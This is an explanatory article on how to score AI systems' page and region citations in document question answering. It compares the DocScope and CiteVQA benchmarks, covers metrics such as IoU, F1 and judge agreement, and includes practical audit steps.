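If every pair had an IoU of 0.50, the average F1 would be 0.67. The actual average was lower because some pairs overlapped much more than others. Some of the annotators who overlapped least may have marked entirely different content. Annotators also didn't always agree on which pages were relevant. Their agreement on Gwet's AC2, where 1 is perfect, was 0.76 overall but only 0.33 on a set of French physics lectures.

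Using a parser to set the boundaries removes most of this variation. Ma and colleagues say that their parser draws nearly identical boundaries each time it processes a document. They also trained one small model on 3,000 examples from their pipeline and another on 5,000 human-annotated examples from the same PDFs. On a test set from ViDoRe V3, the first model found 79.5% of the evidence and the second found 83.4%, by a lenient measure, so the automatic labels seem to identify much the same content as the human annotations.

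Using the parser's boundaries loses detail, however. In the running example, CiteVQA's method would make the whole table on page 14 the gold region. A system could match it by drawing a box around the whole table, and the reader would still have to find the northern division's row.

People and parsers can also share the work, with the parser setting each region's boundaries and people deciding which regions count as evidence. *Emerging Region Retrieval from Next-Token-Prediction* (2026) describes converting ViDoRe V3's hand-drawn boxes into parser regions this way. Software first selected every parser region that touched a human box, and a model rated how relevant each was to the question. Two annotators then reviewed the labels independently and accepted a region only if it contained direct or indispensable evidence.

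If the boxes stay hand-drawn, an evaluator can keep every annotator's version and compare a system's output with the closest one, as Loison and colleagues do. An evaluator can also settle on a single version. In *Attention Grounded Enhancement for Visual Document Retrieval* (2025), a senior annotator keeps the clearer box if two boxes have the same label and an IoU above 0.7, and otherwise draws a refined one.

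### A procedure for private documents

At DocScope's pace, annotating 100 questions would take about 20 hours, not counting review. ViDoRe V3's more thorough process took about 12,000 hours, or nearly four hours per question, though that includes writing the questions and answers and having several people judge the same pages.

Someone auditing a system on her own documents could proceed as follows:

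1. **Collect realistic questions.** Use questions that users have already asked, or ask colleagues to write some from a summary. Loison and colleagues gave many of their question writers only summaries, because people looking at a page tend to ask for facts they can copy from it.
2. **Write down the conventions.** Decide whether a box should cover a table row or the whole table. Number pages by their position in the PDF, since the printed numbers often differ.
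3. **Search the whole document.** Search the text for each key figure in every likely format, such as "48.0 million" and "48,000". A model can also suggest pages, provided it misses very few. In a test by Loison and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-32B caught 98% of the relevant pages, although only 32% of its suggestions were relevant. Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer false suggestions but missed 22% of the relevant pages.
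4. **Record alternatives.** If two passages give the same fact, list them as substitutes. Include corrections and footnotes that could change the answer.
5. **Test the evidence.** Ask a colleague to answer from the gold evidence alone. Then remove each piece in turn, treating substitutes as one piece, and check that the answer no longer follows.
6. **Annotate a sample twice.** Have two people mark the same 30 or so questions independently. If they often disagree, clarify the conventions before continuing.
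7. **Check the records automatically.** Confirm that every box lies on a listed page and every fact has a box. In VL-DocIR, the stored page numbers fully matched the boxes for only 84.23% of the questions that draw on several documents.
8. **Review disputed citations.** After testing several systems, inspect the pages they cited that are missing from the gold evidence. Add any that hold valid evidence, then rescore every system against the corrected version.

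## Asking for the evidence and scoring the pages

An evaluator can compare a system's evidence with the gold evidence only if the system writes its evidence in a form that software can read. Without instructions, a model might mention "the table on page 14" in one answer and no page in the next.

For DocScope, Feng and colleagues therefore specify the response format in the prompt, the instructions that accompany each document and question. Every sentence that states a fact from the document must end with exactly one citation containing a page number, the number printed on the page and a bounding box. Sentences that only calculate or reason from facts already cited need no citation. The model then writes its final answer between opening and closing tags.

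The prompt also asks for short sentences with one fact each. If a model wrote "Revenue was 48.0 million euros and the headcount was 320" with a single citation at the end, a program couldn't tell which figure the citation supports. In the required format, the system in the running example might respond like this:

| Text | Page in the file | Printed page number |
|---|---|---|
| The northern division's revenue was 48.0 million euros. | 14 | 12 |
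| The northern division had 320 employees. | 6 | 4 |
| Dividing the revenue by the headcount gives 150,000 euros. | No citation needed | |
| 150,000 euros (between the answer tags) | No citation needed | |

Each of the first two rows would also include a box. A program can now assemble the trajectory. The page numbers form P, the boxes form R, the cited sentences form F, and the text between the tags is a.

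If the document doesn't contain the answer, the model must write "Unanswerable" between the tags, but it should still cite the places it checked. Feng and colleagues leave these questions out of the page scores.

### File pages and printed pages

The table has two page numbers because many PDFs begin with a cover and a contents page that have no printed number. The 14th page of such a file has "12" printed at the bottom, so a citation to "page 12" could mean either the 12th page of the file or the 14th.

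Feng and colleagues mark each page's position in the file, counting from 1, with text before and after the page image. The model must copy that number into the main page field. It enters the page's printed number in a separate field, or "none" if the page doesn't show one. Only the file position counts towards the page score.

Recording both numbers helps an auditor spot a simple mistake. If a model cites the revenue table with "12" in both fields, it probably found the right page and copied the wrong number. The citation still counts as an error, and a reader who types 12 into a PDF viewer may land two pages too early.

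In CiteVQA, Ma and colleagues ask the model to follow each piece of evidence with a tag that gives a page number and coordinates. Their prompt tells the model to count pages from 1 and ignore the printed numbers. The prompt has no field for the printed number and doesn't mention page markers.

### Precision, recall and F1

Page localisation means naming the pages that hold the evidence. To score it, an evaluator compares the cited pages P with the gold pages P\*:

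precision = |P ∩ P\*| ÷ |P|

recall = |P ∩ P\*| ÷ |P\*|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here |P ∩ P\*| is the number of gold pages that the system cited. Precision is the share of cited pages that are gold, and recall is the share of gold pages that the system cited. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

In the running example, the gold pages are 14 and 41 and the system cites 14 and 6. One of its two citations is right and it finds one of the two gold pages, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Other responses to the same question would score as follows:

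| Cited pages | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 14 and 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 14, 41 and 6 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 14, 41 and eight others | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| All 60 pages | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

An auditor should look at recall first, because a missing page can force a reader to search the entire report, while an extra page takes her perhaps a minute to check. The auditor should then look at precision, because a system can always reach full recall by citing the whole document, which would be useless to the reader.

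Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) observed this trade-off in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, to support its answers with better quotations, which software then matched to regions of the document. The share of evidence for which the model cited the right page rose from 63.2% to 73.8%. But the model also gave more citations per response, up from 2.1 to 4.6, and its region precision fell from 37.6% to 26.5%. When they cut its citations back to the original number, the gain in region recall disappeared.

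An evaluator also has to decide how to average over questions. Feng and colleagues use micro-averaging, which adds up the page counts for all questions before dividing. Suppose a second question asks how many charts a report contains, and the system correctly cites all 18 pages that have one. Over both questions it has found 19 of 20 gold pages, a micro-averaged recall of 0.95. Averaging the two questions' recalls, 0.5 and 1.0, gives 0.75. Micro-averaging gives more weight to questions with many evidence pages, so a system that often fails on one-page questions can still score well.

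### Page scores in DocScope and CiteVQA

Newer models have replaced most of those tested in these May 2026 benchmarks. The table shows the six proprietary models in DocScope. Values marked "about" were calculated from the other two scores in the row.

| Model | Page precision (%) | Page recall (%) | Page F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.0 | about 83 | 87.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.9 | about 88 | 86.0 |
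| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 79 | 90.1 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | about 83 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 73.3 | 85.4 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | about 85 | 72.4 | 78.4 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest F1 because it rarely cites a wrong page. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is third on F1 but finds more of the evidence, so it would suit a reader who prefers an unnecessary page to a missing one. GPT-5.4 has almost the same F1 as Qwen3.6-Plus but misses about twice as many gold pages.

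These precision figures are slightly too low because the gold evidence omits some valid pages. If GPT-5.4's disputed pages held good evidence at the rate found in the review described earlier (11 in 50), its precision would rise by about three points.

Ma and colleagues report page recall for CiteVQA but not page precision, and they count only pages with crucial evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 83.4%, while the older Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.8% and 90.3%. Citing extra pages doesn't lower recall, so the older models may have scored higher because they cited more pages.

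### Why one model's page recall differs so much

Qwen3.6-Plus found 85.4% of the gold pages in DocScope but only 49.9% in CiteVQA. Two other models' scores fell by a similar amount, while GPT-5.4 did much better in CiteVQA. The table uses only CiteVQA's single-document questions, which are closer to DocScope's.

| Model | DocScope page recall (%) | CiteVQA page recall, single document (%) |
|---|---|---|
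| GPT-5.4 | 72.4 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.4 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 86.1 | 50.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 82.8 | 44.8 |

The documents are an unlikely cause. Qwen3.6-Plus did no better on single documents than on groups, and CiteVQA's PDFs are shorter on average than DocScope's. About half of the single-document questions are in Chinese, but the language doesn't seem to have been a problem, because the model's answers scored 87.1 out of 100, slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 86.7.

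The definition of gold pages doesn't explain much either. CiteVQA's automatic pipeline may have overlooked valid pages, but GPT-5.4 reached 88.5% against the same gold pages. The benchmarks also average scores differently, since CiteVQA's overall scores match an average over questions. But Qwen3.6-Plus's high score in DocScope doesn't depend on a few questions with many pages, because 78% of its correct answers there came with every gold page.

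Image resolution does not seem to explain the fall in recall, even though small print is hard to read in a reduced image. Ma and colleagues reduced the screenshots for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, but recall fell by about as much for Qwen3.6-Plus, which received the same full-resolution screenshots as GPT-5.4.

The models may also have left out citations, especially since Ma and colleagues capped responses at 4,096 tokens (word fragments), compared with 16,384 in DocScope. Liu and colleagues reran six open models, though not Qwen3.6-Plus, on 719 of CiteVQA's questions with its original prompt. Gemma 4 31B gave a readable citation in 99.4% of its responses and Qwen3.5-27B in 86.6%, yet both had a page recall of only 45.5%. Missing citations therefore explain little of the drop for these two models, which usually cited a page but often the wrong one.

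In DocScope, the model can copy a page's number from the marker next to its image. If CiteVQA's images come without markers, the model has to count the images, and it could read the right table on page 23 but cite page 21. The instructions Ma and colleagues published with their code list no option for markers, although the code could still add them.

DocScope offers some indirect support for this idea. The interface for Intern-S1-Pro, a very large open model, limited the number of images, so Feng and colleagues merged each document's pages into 20 images. Of the pages Intern-S1-Pro cited, 25.2% were right, compared with 69.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B, which answered about as many questions correctly. Merging may have broken the link between a page and its number, though it could also have made the pages harder to read.

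When Liu and colleagues asked models to quote their evidence, they ignored the models' page numbers as unreliable and used software to search the whole document for each quotation. Gemma 4 31B's page recall rose from 45.5% to 59.0%. The model had apparently read some of the right passages but given the wrong page numbers for them. Some of the gain may also come from the search software, which can sometimes find the right page from a poor quotation.

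The missing-marker explanation is still a hypothesis, and a simple version of it doesn't fit every model. GPT-5.4 also worked from screenshots in CiteVQA, and Qwen3-VL-32B did as well there as in DocScope. Missing markers could explain these results only if some models count images much better than others. An easy test would be to run Qwen3.6-Plus on the same CiteVQA questions with and without page markers, changing nothing else.

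An auditor who sees low page recall in her own system can look for numbering errors by subtracting the gold page number from the cited page number. If the difference is the same throughout a document, the model is probably citing printed page numbers. If it grows towards the end, the model is probably miscounting. Differences with no pattern suggest the model cited the wrong passages.

### Evidence spread across a document

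A correct page number is of limited use if the answer depends on several pages and the system finds only some of them. Feng and colleagues examined how answer accuracy in DocScope varied with the arrangement of the gold pages. In the running example, the two gold pages are 27 pages apart and form two clusters. A table that runs from page 20 to page 23 has four gold pages, but they form a single cluster.

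Accuracy generally fell as the number of evidence pages rose, though not steadily. It fell more clearly as the widest gap between neighbouring evidence pages grew and as the evidence formed more clusters. The distance from the first evidence page to the last had a similar effect. Whether the evidence came early or late in the document made no clear difference.

So a long table on consecutive pages may be easier for a model than two numbers at opposite ends of a report. The result is based on answers, not page recall, so it doesn't show whether the models missed the distant page or found it but failed to combine the facts. Questions with scattered evidence may also be harder for other reasons, such as requiring more comparisons.

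CiteVQA's page scores suggest that finding the pages is at least part of the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro's page recall was 88.8% with a single document and 91.5% when Ma and colleagues added documents that held no evidence. It fell to 81.4% when the evidence was spread over several documents. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the same pattern. GPT-5.4's recall fell in both multi-document settings, from 88.5% with a single document to 79.9% with the added documents and 75.4% with the evidence spread out. The questions differ between the three settings, so their difficulty could account for some of these changes.

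### Does the format test obedience?

A model that finds the right page can still lose all credit if it cites the page in the wrong format. DocScope's prompt forbids phrases such as "on page 5" and warns against leaving out a closing bracket. The page score therefore arguably also partly measures how well a model follows formatting rules.

The results partly support this objection. Qwen3.5-122B answered 63.6% of DocScope's questions correctly and Qwen3.5-27B answered 66.4%, with page precision of 79.1% and 78.4%. But the larger model's page recall was only about 42%, compared with 86.1% for the smaller one. Since the larger model answered nearly as many questions correctly, it seems more likely that it often left out citations, or wrote them in a form the program couldn't read, than that it found only half as many of the pages. The scores alone can't confirm this.

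Liu and colleagues saw such failures with Qwen3-VL-30B, which gave a readable box in only 33.1% of its responses under CiteVQA's format. When they read the other responses, they found few refusals or cut-off answers. Most answered the question and then described the location in words, using page numbers, section titles or table names. A reader could have followed many of those directions, but the evaluation gave them no credit.

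Asking for quotations instead raised that model's share of readable citations to 75.8% but lowered Qwen3.5-9B's from 63.3% to 49.2%, so no single format suits every model.

A strict format is still reasonable if the citations feed into software. A program that highlights the cited row needs coordinates and will show nothing if a bracket is missing. But a formatting error has a different remedy from a failure to find evidence, so an auditor should report both the page scores and the share of responses with a readable citation. She can also recalculate the page scores, counting page numbers the model gave in ordinary prose. A large difference between the two sets of scores would suggest that the format lowered the original scores.

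### What citations cost

Having to cite every fact might distract a model and make its answers worse. It might also improve them, because the model has to write down each figure before using it. A clean test would give one model the same questions with and without the citation instructions, but recent studies provide only partial comparisons.

Liu and colleagues compared citing by coordinates with citing by quotation, but didn't test answers without citations. For five of their six models, the answer scores for the two methods differed by at most 2.3 points out of 100. Qwen3-VL-8B dropped from 59.6 with coordinates to 53.4 with quotations, and it lost 16.7 points on questions that need calculation. Liu and colleagues explain that the coordinate prompt contains a worked calculation, which led the model to write out its arithmetic, while the quotation format led it to give only the answer.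 If they're right, the score fell because the model left out the intermediate steps. DocScope's format allows such steps because its answers can include sentences of pure reasoning.

Systems built specially for documents may have more trouble. Feng and colleagues tried several, which either struggled to write usable trajectories or performed much worse when asked for them. DocScope therefore reports only their answer scores.

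*DocSeeker* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a model trained to write structured reasoning grounded in evidence. On MMLongBench-Doc, its accuracy was 14.7 percentage points higher than without this method. Its output was nearly twice as long, but response time rose only from 19 to 25 seconds, because processing the page images takes most of the time. The gain can't be credited to the citations alone, since the training also changed the model.

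An auditor can run the missing comparison on her own documents. She should count the questions whose result changes, as well as compare the two averages. Suppose that out of 100 questions, adding the citation instructions turns eight right answers wrong and five wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by three points, but if the instructions had no real effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur more than half the time. She would need many more questions to conclude that asking for citations lowers accuracy.

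## Scoring the regions on the page

Region grounding means marking where on a page the evidence lies, usually with a bounding box. A system's box almost never matches the gold box exactly, so an evaluator has to decide how much difference to accept.

### Two ways to measure overlap

Let G be the gold region and B the system's box. An evaluator can compare them by IoU, the measure used earlier for annotators' boxes, or by coverage:

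IoU = |G ∩ B| ÷ |G ∪ B|

coverage = |G ∩ B| ÷ |G|

Here |G ∩ B| is the shared area and |G ∪ B| the combined area. IoU falls if the system's box is too small or too large. Coverage is the share of the gold region that lies inside the system's box, so a box that is too large doesn't lower it.

Suppose the revenue table on page 14 of the running example has ten rows of equal height. The table is 0.8 of the page wide and 0.30 of the page tall, so it takes up 0.24 of the page's area, and each row takes up 0.024. Because each row lies inside the table, the IoU between a row and the table is 0.024 ÷ 0.24 = 0.10, whichever of the two is gold.

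A box commonly counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026). CiteVQA uses this threshold for its region recall, the share of crucial elements that a system's boxes match. DocScope instead uses a model judge to label the regions, following rules that depend on what each region contains.

| Gold region | Cited region | IoU | Coverage | DocScope's rules | IoU threshold of 0.5 |
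|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row | Whole table | 0.10 | 1.00 | Covered | Rejected |
| Whole table | Row | 0.10 | 0.10 | Imprecise | Rejected |
| Row | Neighbouring row | 0 | 0 | Not covered | Rejected |

Only the second of these cases can arise in CiteVQA, because its gold regions are whole elements. Ma and colleagues instruct models in their prompt not to select a single row, and De Grandis and colleagues likewise tell models to box the entire table, paragraph or figure. A system that boxes only the northern division's row therefore breaks the instructions, though most readers would find that box more helpful.

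Whole elements have an advantage because IoU is very sensitive to small errors on thin regions. If a system draws a box of the right size but 1% of the page too low (3 mm on an A4 sheet), its IoU with the table is still 0.94. For a single row, only 3% of the page tall, the same error lowers the IoU to 0.50. When the gold evidence marks individual rows, IoU therefore penalises errors that a reader would barely notice.

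### DocScope's labels and formulas

For DocScope, Feng and colleagues use GPT-5.5 as the judge. It receives an image of the page with the gold regions outlined in green and the system's boxes in red, and gives each gold region one of three labels:

- **Covered:** the red boxes together contain all or nearly all of the region's content.
- **Imprecise:** they clearly overlap the region but miss a substantial part.
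- **Not covered:** they don't meaningfully overlap it.

The judge also follows special rules for tables and lists. If the gold region is a row, column or cell, boxing the whole table counts as covering it. If the gold region is one item in a bulleted or numbered list, boxing the whole list counts only as imprecise. The difference may be justified because a table row makes little sense without its column headings, while a list item can usually stand alone. It may still seem arbitrary, since either box could leave the reader with ten lines to search.

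Let c be the number of covered regions on a page, m the number of imprecise ones, g the number of gold regions and n the number of boxes the system drew. The strict score counts only covered regions as hits, so h = c. The lenient score also counts imprecise ones, so h = c + m. For one page:

recall = h ÷ g

precision = min(h, n) ÷ n

F1 combines precision and recall in the same way as for pages, and Feng and colleagues again use micro-averaging. Under a rule known as stage decoupling, the region score counts only correctly found pages, so that a wrong page doesn't lower both the page score and the region score.

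In the running example, only page 14 counts, so the box on page 6 and the headcount on page 41 don't affect the scores. The system's box around the southern division's row doesn't overlap the gold row, so recall, precision and F1 are all 0. If the system had boxed the whole table on page 14, it would have scored 1 on all three measures.

CiteVQA would also reject the southern row, because its IoU with the whole table is only 0.10.

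### One large box can earn a perfect score

DocScope's precision formula uses a minimum to keep precision from exceeding 1. It otherwise could, because the judge labels gold regions rather than the system's boxes, and one box can cover several gold regions. But the cap also gives full precision to a single box around the whole page.

Suppose a page has three gold regions, each covering 2.4% of its area. System A draws one box around the entire page. System B draws three tight boxes, two exactly right and one in the wrong place.

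| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A: one whole-page box | 3 ÷ 3 = 1 | min(3, 1) ÷ 1 = 1 | 1 |
| System B: three tight boxes | 2 ÷ 3 | min(2, 3) ÷ 3 = 2 ÷ 3 | 0.67 |

System A gets a perfect score even though it identifies only the page that contains the evidence. The judge's instructions allow this because they give credit however large or loose the box is. The list rule prevents this only when the evidence is a list item. The prompt for the tested models also encourages large boxes by instructing an uncertain model to draw a conservative one that safely contains the evidence.

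The formula can also penalise a careful system. DocScope's format requires a citation after every fact, so a system that takes two facts from one table may cite the table twice. Unless the scoring software merges identical boxes, the citations count as two boxes for one gold region, and the system's precision is min(1, 2) ÷ 2 = 0.5.

Another option is to combine all the gold regions into one area and all the system's boxes into another, then calculate a single IoU. *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents* (2026) describes a dataset, TRIG, that uses this method. System A would score 0.07 and System B 0.50, and citing the same table twice would not change the score. But a large gold region would count for more than a small one, even if the small one contained the decisive number.

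An auditor who prefers DocScope's labels can keep them and also report how much of the page the system's boxes cover. A gold region in DocScope covers 9.79% of its page on average. If a system's boxes typically cover half the page, high recall is only a weak sign that the system located the evidence.

### Region scores in DocScope and CiteVQA

The table shows DocScope's region scores from May 2026 for the six proprietary models and two open ones.

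| Model | Strict F1 (%) | Lenient F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.4 | 71.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.5 | 55.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.9 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.7 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 29.6 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.8 | 45.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.5 | 9.2 |

These scores are far below the page scores, even though they cover only pages the model found. The difference between strict and lenient F1 shows how often a model boxed part of the evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 gains 20 points under the lenient score and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 11, so Opus more often finds the right place but leaves some evidence outside its box.

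GPT-5.4's lead may partly come from stage decoupling. It found only 72.4% of the gold pages, against 90.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the two models' region scores are based on different pages. If GPT-5.4 missed the harder pages, it also avoided the harder regions. Multiplying each model's strict F1 by its page recall gives 41.6 for GPT-5.4 and 40.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reduces the lead from 13 points to less than two. This is only a rough estimate because F1 is not recall, but an auditor should compare systems on the pages that all of them found.

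Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than GPT-5.4 on CiteVQA, the reverse of their order on DocScope. Ma and colleagues report a region recall of 66.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 31.0% for GPT-5.4 and 7.7% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 differ by less than five points in page recall, so most of the gap comes from locating the right region within the page. GPT-5.4 may draw large boxes, which count as correct on DocScope but fail CiteVQA's threshold of 0.5.

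### Lower scores on the right pages

Feng and colleagues also ran an oracle test, in which the evaluator gives the model the correct output of one stage. They gave four models the gold pages instead of the full document. The stronger models' strict region F1 fell, even though the evidence should have been easier to find.

Feng and colleagues explain the drop with two examples. With the full document, Claude Sonnet 4.6 drew two large boxes over a table and happened to include the gold row. With only the gold pages, it drew one smaller box around the wrong row. GPT-5.4 did much the same on a financial table, where its smaller box landed several rows away from the evidence. They conclude that models attempt more precise boxes when they have fewer pages to search, but don't place them accurately.

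In both examples, the higher score with the full document came from large boxes that DocScope's rules don't penalize. These boxes give no evidence that the model had identified the relevant row. A reader might well still prefer a box around the whole table, which at least contains the right row, to a box around the wrong row, which points to a wrong number.

Two examples can't show how often this happens, and stage decoupling suggests another explanation. With the full document, the evaluator scores regions only on pages the model found on its own. When the model is given the gold pages, it can cite pages it would otherwise have missed, and the evaluator scores their regions too. If those regions are harder, the average can fall even if the model draws the same boxes on the pages it had already found. Comparing scores and box sizes on the same pages in both settings would show how much each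 explanation contributes.

### Does the score measure drawing skill?

One objection to scoring boxes is that a system may find the right evidence but be bad at writing coordinates. Its region score would then be a poor measure of how well it finds evidence.

Ma and colleagues tested this on CiteVQA by sorting the failures under Strict Attributed Accuracy (SAA), its joint measure of answer and citation. They put each failure into one of four categories:

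1. **Wrong answer.**
2. **Wrong page:** the answer is right, but the citation is on the wrong page or there is no box.
3. **Wrong element:** the page is right, but the box barely touches any crucial element.
4. **Imprecise boundary:** the box overlaps a crucial element, but not precisely enough.

Imprecise boundaries made up only 1.0% to 5.0% of each model's failures, while wrong pages and wrong elements together made up 34.8% to 51.7%. The remaining failures were wrong answers, so imprecise boundaries account for at most about one in eight failures where the answer was correct. Ma and colleagues conclude that models mostly cite the wrong evidence and that imprecise boundaries are a minor problem.

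The definitions support part of this conclusion. Ma and colleagues separate wrong elements from imprecise boundaries using both IoU and the shared area divided by the area of the smaller box. They count a failure as an imprecise boundary if either measure is high enough for the best-matching pair of boxes. This category therefore includes answers that cite one element perfectly but miss another, so poorly drawn boxes may be even rarer than the percentages suggest.

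The imprecise-boundary category also includes some errors unrelated to how the box was drawn. The southern division's row lies entirely inside the gold table, so the shared area divided by the smaller area is 1. If the running example failed under SAA, its box on page 14 would count as an imprecise boundary, even though it marks the wrong division's revenue.

The breakdown is less reliable for ruling out coordinate problems. It records where the boxes landed, but a box can land far from the evidence either because the model chose the wrong passage or because it wrote the right location in the wrong form.

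Newer models can draw accurate boxes in other settings. In *BOP-Refer*, Hodan, Bhat and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to draw boxes around everyday and industrial objects in photographs, given a description. Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with an average precision of 72.6%, a score that combines precision and recall at IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The same model could do worse on documents, because one row among ten similar rows is harder to pick out than a mug on a table. But such errors would come more from choosing the wrong row than from drawing the box inaccurately.

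### Image resolution

In the experiment with Qwen3-VL-235B described earlier, Ma and colleagues also measured region recall and tried a quarter of the pixels:

| Pixels per page, relative to the standard limit | Answer score | Region recall (%) | SAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 72.3 | 11.3 | 22.5 |
| Half | 66.8 | 4.2 | 11.8 |
| Quarter | 53.5 | 1.6 | 5.3 |

Halving the pixels lowered the model's answer score by 8% and its region recall by nearly two-thirds. A model can often recognise a blurred number and infer its meaning from the surrounding text. Placing a box requires locating the number exactly, and less blur is enough to disrupt that.

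CiteVQA's rankings compare models that received different images. Gemini models read the PDFs directly, while most open models received screenshots reduced from 150 dots per inch to fit within 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which leaves an A4 page with about a third of its original pixels. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may explain part of the gap between proprietary and open models. Reduced resolution can't explain the 7.7% region recall of Qwen3.6-Plus, which received full-resolution screenshots.

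### When a correct box gets no credit

Models and benchmarks use different coordinate formats. DocScope's prompt specifies values from 0 to 1, and CiteVQA's specifies values from 0 to 1,000. Both put the horizontal coordinate first. Gemini's usual format also runs from 0 to 1,000 but puts the vertical coordinate first, according to Google Cloud's documentation. Hodan and colleagues list the same format for Gemma, horizontal-first values from 0 to 1,000 for Qwen, and pixels for GPT and Claude. None of these model families normally uses DocScope's scale, so every model had to convert its coordinates.

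A model can lose all credit if the conversion of its box coordinates fails. If none of a system's boxes on a page lie within DocScope's range of 0 to 1, the software labels every gold region on that page as not covered, without running the judge. A model that drew perfect boxes on a scale of 0 to 1,000 would therefore score zero. This could explain why Gemma 4 26B has a strict F1 of only 7.5%. However, the larger Gemma 4 31B scored 27.3%, so the family's usual format can't be the whole explanation.

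CiteVQA has a possible problem with the order of the axes. Ma and colleagues define x1 as the left edge and y1 as the top edge in their prompt, but the sample answer cites a paragraph as follows:

x1 = 536, y1 = 65, x2 = 642, y2 = 656

As defined, this paragraph's box is 106 units wide and 591 tall, an odd shape for a paragraph. A table caption in the sample is similarly narrow, at 14 units wide and 306 tall. Swapping the axes would give both boxes the expected shape. The instructions for collecting the gold evidence list the vertical coordinate first, so the example boxes probably follow that order under the wrong labels.

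A model might follow the definition or copy the example, and the two lead to very different scores. If a model boxes this paragraph perfectly but swaps the axes, its box and the gold box overlap only in a square of 106 by 106 units. The IoU is 0.10, and the overlap covers 18% of each box. The result would count as a wrong element in the breakdown, even though the model found the right paragraph.

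Swapped axes could help explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro, which normally puts the vertical coordinate first, did so much better in CiteVQA than in DocScope. They might also explain one of Qwen3-VL-235B's failures, in which the model answered correctly but cited blank or incomplete areas. But Gemma 4 31B normally uses the same order as Gemini and had a region recall of only 11.6%, and Qwen3.6-Plus also had the lowest region score of the proprietary models in DocScope. Swapping the axes in the models' saved responses and rescoring them would show whether axis order explains these results.

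*Think Before You Locate* (2026) shows how much the assumed coordinate scale can affect scores. The 9,630 questions about medical images in its benchmark don't specify a coordinate system. Treating Qwen3.5-27B's numbers as values from 0 to 1,000 instead of pixels raised its average IoU from 2.64% to 13.30%. Models trained for the task scored above 70%, so the wrong scale explained only part of Qwen3.5-27B's low score.

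Some evaluators convert the coordinates themselves. *RSLiveBench-UAV* (2026), a benchmark of aerial images, applies a fixed conversion to each model's declared format. But one conversion per model may not be enough. Voxel51, which makes software for inspecting image datasets, describes a Qwen model that switched from a 0–1,000 scale to a 0–1 scale when only the verb in the request changed. *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (2026) recommends publishing the coordinate system with the score, counting unreadable responses separately from wrong ones, and comparing the scores with the raw output.

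An auditor can check for these problems before testing how well a system finds evidence. She can give it 20 pages and ask it to box something unmistakable on each, such as the main heading. If the boxes miss, she can try reading the coordinates on another scale or with the axes swapped. Headings are usually wider than they are tall, so a set of tall, narrow boxes suggests swapped axes. She should then use one conversion for the whole test, because choosing the best-scoring conversion for each answer would make some wrong boxes match by chance.

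If the system boxes the headings accurately but makes errors in the real test, poor drawing is probably not the cause. To separate the remaining causes, she can ask the system to name the row it is citing. If the box is around the southern row, an answer of "Northern division" suggests a placement error, while "Southern division" suggests that the system chose the wrong evidence.

Liu and colleagues report region recall at several IoU thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.7. If recall rises sharply as the threshold falls, many boxes are close to the evidence but badly sized. If recall hardly changes, most of the boxes that miss the evidence are somewhere else.

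### Checking the judge

DocScope's region scores depend on GPT-5.5's labels, so Feng and colleagues compared those labels with human ones. Several annotators labelled the same 190 gold regions, and the researchers compared four candidate judges against the majority label.

| Judge | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa | Cost per question (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.895 | 0.821 | 0.0132 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.879 | 0.791 | 0.0009 |
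| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.842 | 0.731 | 0.0132 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.774 | 0.631 | 0.0067 |

Accuracy is the share of labels that match the majority. It can look high by chance if one label is very common, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge and the majority would match if each kept its overall mix of labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For GPT-5.5, the figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.41, so its kappa is (0.895 − 0.41) ÷ (1 − 0.41), or about 0.82.

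GPT-5.5 leads Qwen3.6-Plus by three of the 190 regions, too few to show that it is the better judge. Qwen3.6-Plus costs about a fifteenth as much, but even with GPT-5.5, judging one system on all of DocScope's answerable questions costs only about 14 dollars.

The annotators agreed with one another less well. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53, where

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

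Alpha measures agreement among any number of annotators. As with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. A value of 0.53 means the annotators disagreed roughly 47% as much as they would have with random labels.

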